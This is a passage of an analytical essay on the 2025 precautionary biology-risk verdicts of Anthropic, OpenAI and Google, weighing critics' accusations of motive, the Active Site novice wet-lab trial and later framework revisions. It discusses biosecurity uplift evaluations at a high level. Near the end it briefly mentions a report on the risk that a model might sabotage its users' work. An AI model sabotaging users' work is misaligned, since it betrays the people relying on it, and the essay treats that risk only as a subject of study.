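Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that favour them. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and wanted transparency rules for every developer, including Anthropic. On 14 October David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei answered a week later that SB 53, which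 Anthropic had endorsed, exempted developers with annual revenue under $500 million. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because many of them were its customers.

Neither Huang nor Sacks was specifically addressing the biology verdicts, but Anthropic's own account of its policy gives some support to the accusation as applied to them. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had hoped to use evidence from a crossed threshold to press other companies and governments to act. Its staff also expressed more alarm in interviews than the company did in its reports. On the day Opus 4 was released, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to make a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, while the system card left the question open.

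The wording of the verdicts is evidence against the accusation, because a company trying to frighten legislators would do better to announce that its model had crossed the line. Anthropic later acknowledged that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for industry-wide action. xAI made the strongest claim of danger that summer but issued no precautionary verdict. OpenAI released gpt-oss within three weeks of the agent and argued that gpt-oss would add little to the biological abilities of existing open models. That argument is hard to reconcile with a campaign to restrict open competitors.

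Other critics thought the companies had done too little, or acted too late. AI Lab Watch suspected that OpenAI should have classified o3 as High in April. On the day of the Opus 4 release, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in his newsletter Obsolete that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had released an ASL-3 model without fully doing so. He also objected that a company could rewrite its commitments and judge its own compliance, with no penalty beyond lost reputation.

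Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that only its board could approve such changes. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted that but pointed out that the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests. This dispute is about ASL-4, so it doesn't bear on whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

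### What would count as evidence of motive

Good evidence of such a motive would connect an outside pressure to the decision. It could be a record, made at the time, of the decision-makers discussing a legal deadline or press coverage, or a verdict that changed between drafts while the test results stayed the same. Testimony from someone involved would also count, especially if it went against their interests. The pressure must also have changed the outcome, because a company can welcome a side effect of a decision it would have made anyway.

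No public evidence about regulation meets this standard. Anthropic already hoped to influence governments when it designed its policy in 2023, and that hope applied equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company cleared. The evidence about reputation doesn't meet the standard either. Karnofsky's account shows that the policies were supposed to work through fear of embarrassment, but he doesn't say that this fear decided the verdict on Opus 4.

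The evidence on cost and convenience is better. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to start refining its protections early, a fairly ordinary reason that did not depend on Opus 4's test results. That reason applies only to Anthropic. For OpenAI and Google, readiness as a motive remains an inference from the sequence of events.

Later verdicts may be better documented, because the EU Code requires signatories to explain to the AI Office how they decided to release a model and whether outside parties influenced the decision. The public will see at most a summary, because the Code allows companies to remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

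## Laboratory trials and later verdicts as a check on 2025

Whatever the developers' reasons in 2025, later experiments can show whether the danger they allowed for existed. In February 2026 Active Site, an American research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, published a trial that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund. It is the largest test so far of what beginners achieve in a real laboratory with an AI model.

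### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly gave 76 access to only the internet and 77 access to AI models as well. Both groups attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

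The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines, so this group is a fair stand-in for the baselines in the three developers' thresholds. The other group could choose freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under ASL-3, as well as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which their developers had cleared.

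Participants had five tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and picked their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The researchers preregistered their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people did so, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. The table adds the rates for single tasks, as rounded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain summary of the trial.

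| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | +3 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

No difference in the table is statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closest, with a p-value of 0.059.

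### Why nine completions settle little

The model group's completion rate for the core tasks was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6%, the interval runs from a model group rate of 1.6%, which would mean that models badly mislead beginners, to 17%, which would mean that models help them a great deal. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

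Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. Completion turned out to be much rarer, and they calculated that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Even if models had doubled the odds, a null result was more likely than not. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13%.

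The few successes also clustered in the same participants. If success on each core task had been independent, the rates in the table imply that about 2% of the model group and 1.2% of the internet group would have passed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because some participants were more capable overall. The main result thus depends on a handful of unusually capable beginners, and random assignment could easily have put one or two more of them in either group.

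Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, so that results on one task could inform the estimate for another, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The estimated uplift was 1.32 for the three core tasks together (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, including tasks not attempted in the trial, it was 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that AI models help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than a registered one, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar pooled estimates.

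These estimates are compatible with no effect or a modest one, and make a large one unlikely. How large an effect would have mattered depends on the developer. Anthropic's threat analysis, the basis for the thresholds in its May 2025 planning trial, had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable. Both upper bounds that Hong and colleagues calculated, 2.35 and 2.62, are below that figure.

This comparison is suggestive at best, because an attack involves more than laboratory work and gains at separate stages can multiply. A 1.4-fold uplift at each of three independent stages would give about a 2.7-fold uplift overall. The researchers also warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They had left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and tested beginners with little practice using the models.

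The trial can't show whether the models that received precautionary verdicts were more dangerous than those that did not, because participants switched freely between Opus 4, o3 and other models, and the result covers all of them together. The researchers' list of models does not name ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which came out while the trial was running. If the verdicts rested on new evidence, laboratory trials should eventually find help from newer models that similar trials did not find with older ones, but no comparable trial of older models exists.

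### Signs of smaller gains

Many participants failed late in a task, and the yes-or-no results don't show how far they got. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of the 22 steps. That count overstates the evidence, because someone who drops out at an early step also misses every later one, so a small early lead is counted again at later steps. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

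The clearest gain was in growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The difference is statistically significant, but the comparison excludes everyone who gave up and is one of many the researchers made.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although troubleshooting from images was one of the skills that had worried the virology test's developers.

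The result surprised specialists. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that several people had since lowered their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collected the predictions, found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the result and one another's answers. The forecasters also thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. On that view, an uplift of about 1.4 would add little to that likelihood.

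In the spring of 2025, developers had seen the same benchmark scores as these forecasters. If the forecasters overestimated what high scores mean for a beginner in the lab, the developers may have done so too. That would not make the developers' caution a mistake, because they had claimed only that they could not rule out the danger.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Sceptics think text can't replace practice. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that models help with research and planning, but that most later steps are manual and depend on equipment and skill that takes years to acquire. Olvera concludes that because every step must succeed, help with some of them would leave an unskilled attacker's odds extremely low. The virologist Michael Imperiale made a similar point in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which adds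 that a textbook alone can't teach anyone to work out why a delicate experiment has failed.

Few people in either group finished the core tasks, which fits this view, and the trial left out several of the obstacles that Olvera stresses. Two of its findings fit less well. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, which was thought to need a practised eye and careful handling, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The model group's worst failure, on assembling DNA, came partly from a step done at a computer. Hong and colleagues reported that models often proposed the wrong materials. Joe Torres, a co-author, told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

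*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined this failure further using the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before starting practical work on the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and the right way to combine them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (about 21%) succeeded, so the rest seemed to have failed because of poor manual technique.

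The notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 33 people used the right materials, and 29 of them also used a method that could have worked. Dividing the 12 successes by those 29 gives a rate of 41%. People who chose well may have been more able in general, so the others might not have done as well with the same materials. The 41% also covers only people with models, so it doesn't measure uplift. It does indicate that much of the failure came from the advice rather than the lab work, and better models can improve the advice.

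Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models handled badly written questions much worse. The researchers expect that a trial of newer models could find more uplift. If they are right, Hong and colleagues tested models just before their advice became reliable, and the 2025 verdicts came about a year early. But correct answers to old questions don't show that a newer model can guide a beginner through eight weeks of work, and Active Site, which plans further trials, has not yet published a repeat.

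### How the kinds of evidence rank

Earlier laboratory trials were far too small to be a useful check. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people follow basic procedures with or without a version of Claude. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even those with only the internet. A test that everybody passes or nearly everybody fails can't show that a model helps. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested. Hong and colleagues' result on growing cells is consistent with that, but their result on producing a virus is not.

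Another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave people with no laboratory experience a complex but common procedure to carry out. Some had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, while others had only the internet. This pilot was also too small to give a statistically significant result, and the researchers concluded that watching how people work with a model is useful for more than testing hypotheses.

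Computer-based trials find much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but often did worse than the models alone. On the virology test, according to the Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28% and experts 22%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% unaided.

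So beginners get less from a model than it can provide, and less still when its answers have to work in the lab. Both losses could shrink, because better-designed products might bring out more of a model's knowledge and people may get better at asking.

Anthropic has moved its written trials towards specialists. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, people with doctorates in biology scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial reported in the Claude Mythos Preview card, trained biologists averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a ratio of about 1.7, and graders judged none of the plans fully workable. These results concern a higher threshold than the one behind the 2025 verdicts. They can't show that a novice would gain as much, because a specialist is more able to notice a wrong answer.

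SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks kinds of evidence by strength. Theoretical arguments come lowest, then tests of the model, including question sets and sessions with experts, then trials of people in real laboratories. Only an actual attack or a near miss would be stronger, and even then investigators might struggle to prove that the AI had made the difference. SecureBio compares tests of the model to the test-tube stage of drug development, which is cheap and repeatable but only loosely tied to what happens in a patient. By this ranking, all three 2025 verdicts rested on evidence from the middle of the scale or lower. Anthropic's planning trial came closest to an exception, but its participants only wrote and did no laboratory work.

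SecureBio builds such tests, so it has an interest in defending them. It argues that developers can't wait for trials and that a badly designed trial can mislead too, though it doesn't claim that the tests are as good as trials. If the task is too hard or the participants are the wrong people, readers may conclude that there is no risk when the trial could not have detected one. A false all-clear would also do far more harm than a false alarm. To link the two kinds of evidence, SecureBio suggests recording where a model failed to help participants in a large trial and checking whether cheap tests show the same weakness. Developers could then use those tests to estimate the uplift from each new model.

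Cost is a weaker argument against trials than suggested by SecureBio, which puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered trial at millions. The trial author writing for METR gives $1.9 million for the Active Site trial, an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the FutureHouse question sets that all three developers used. Time is the greater obstacle. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. The METR author therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

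That advice matches what Anthropic said it was doing in May 2025. The author's reason was that question tests could no longer rule out the danger once models outscored the experts, which is also close to the reinterpretation account.

### What became of the three verdicts

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google withdrew its provisional finding and placed Deep Think below the capability threshold. It gave no details of the analysis behind this change. Google also placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold, which Deep Think had met. The table compares the two assessments.

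| | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Significantly assists an actor with few resources, and so substantially increases the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Laboratory question sets | Beat earlier Gemini models | Significantly better again |
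| Expert exercise | Substantial uplift in some parts of an attack | Minimal uplift, mostly time saved |
| Alert threshold | Met | Not met |
| Extra safeguards | Yes | Yes |

Google revised its framework between the two assessments and now calls it "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The threshold used to describe what a model could do for an attacker, and it now depends on how much harm would follow. Under the new threshold, a newer model with better scores received a milder finding, so reinterpretation can lower a verdict as well as raise one.

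Google also had new evidence, some of it reassuring. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training but gave others minimal and sometimes negative help. Google considered early results from the Active Site trial too, which had included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called them a useful signal of how a model's information carries over into physical work. But Gemini 3 Pro had improved notably on a set of DNA-assembly problems, and wrong advice on that kind of work had held back the trial's novices. Because Google had both a new rule and new evidence, outsiders can't tell which cleared the model.

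Under the revised framework, Google's position that August is labeled "cannot rule out being at the CCL", where CCL is the company's abbreviation for the capability threshold. Google applies this label and adds safeguards when, after allowing a margin for uncertainty, it can't exclude that a model has reached a threshold. But it also kept its precautions for Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached even the alert threshold, so by then the safeguards no longer depended on that finding.

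OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry on the same precautionary basis as ChatGPT agent. It did the same for GPT-5's successors that autumn. A precautionary verdict tends to pass from one model to the next, because a company that could not clear one model will rarely be able to clear a stronger one with the same tests. The later High classifications therefore add little support for the first. The novices in the Active Site trial had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, which is too short to learn much about that model.

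Anthropic neither withdrew nor upgraded its finding on Opus 4 in 2025. In early September, its new filters still covered only the Opus 4 family. Later that month, it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, extending the stronger protections to its mid-sized line, which had not required them in May. It released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 in October.

Anthropic handled the same difficulty differently when it assessed AI research. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Its rule about how far below a threshold a model must be was still in force. In biology, doubt of this kind had led Anthropic to apply the next level of safeguards, but this time it published a report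 on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the entire policy. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, introduced published safety roadmaps and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all of its deployed models together. The company now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). CB-1 largely matches the novice threshold behind ASL-3.

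Anthropic's public log of policy changes, which runs to 26 May 2026, records no finding that a model had definitely crossed the novice threshold or that Opus 4 had been below it. The company usually reports such findings in system cards, so their absence from the log is weak evidence either way. In the last revision listed in this area, on 26 May, Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", which is close to the reason Google had given for rewriting its own.
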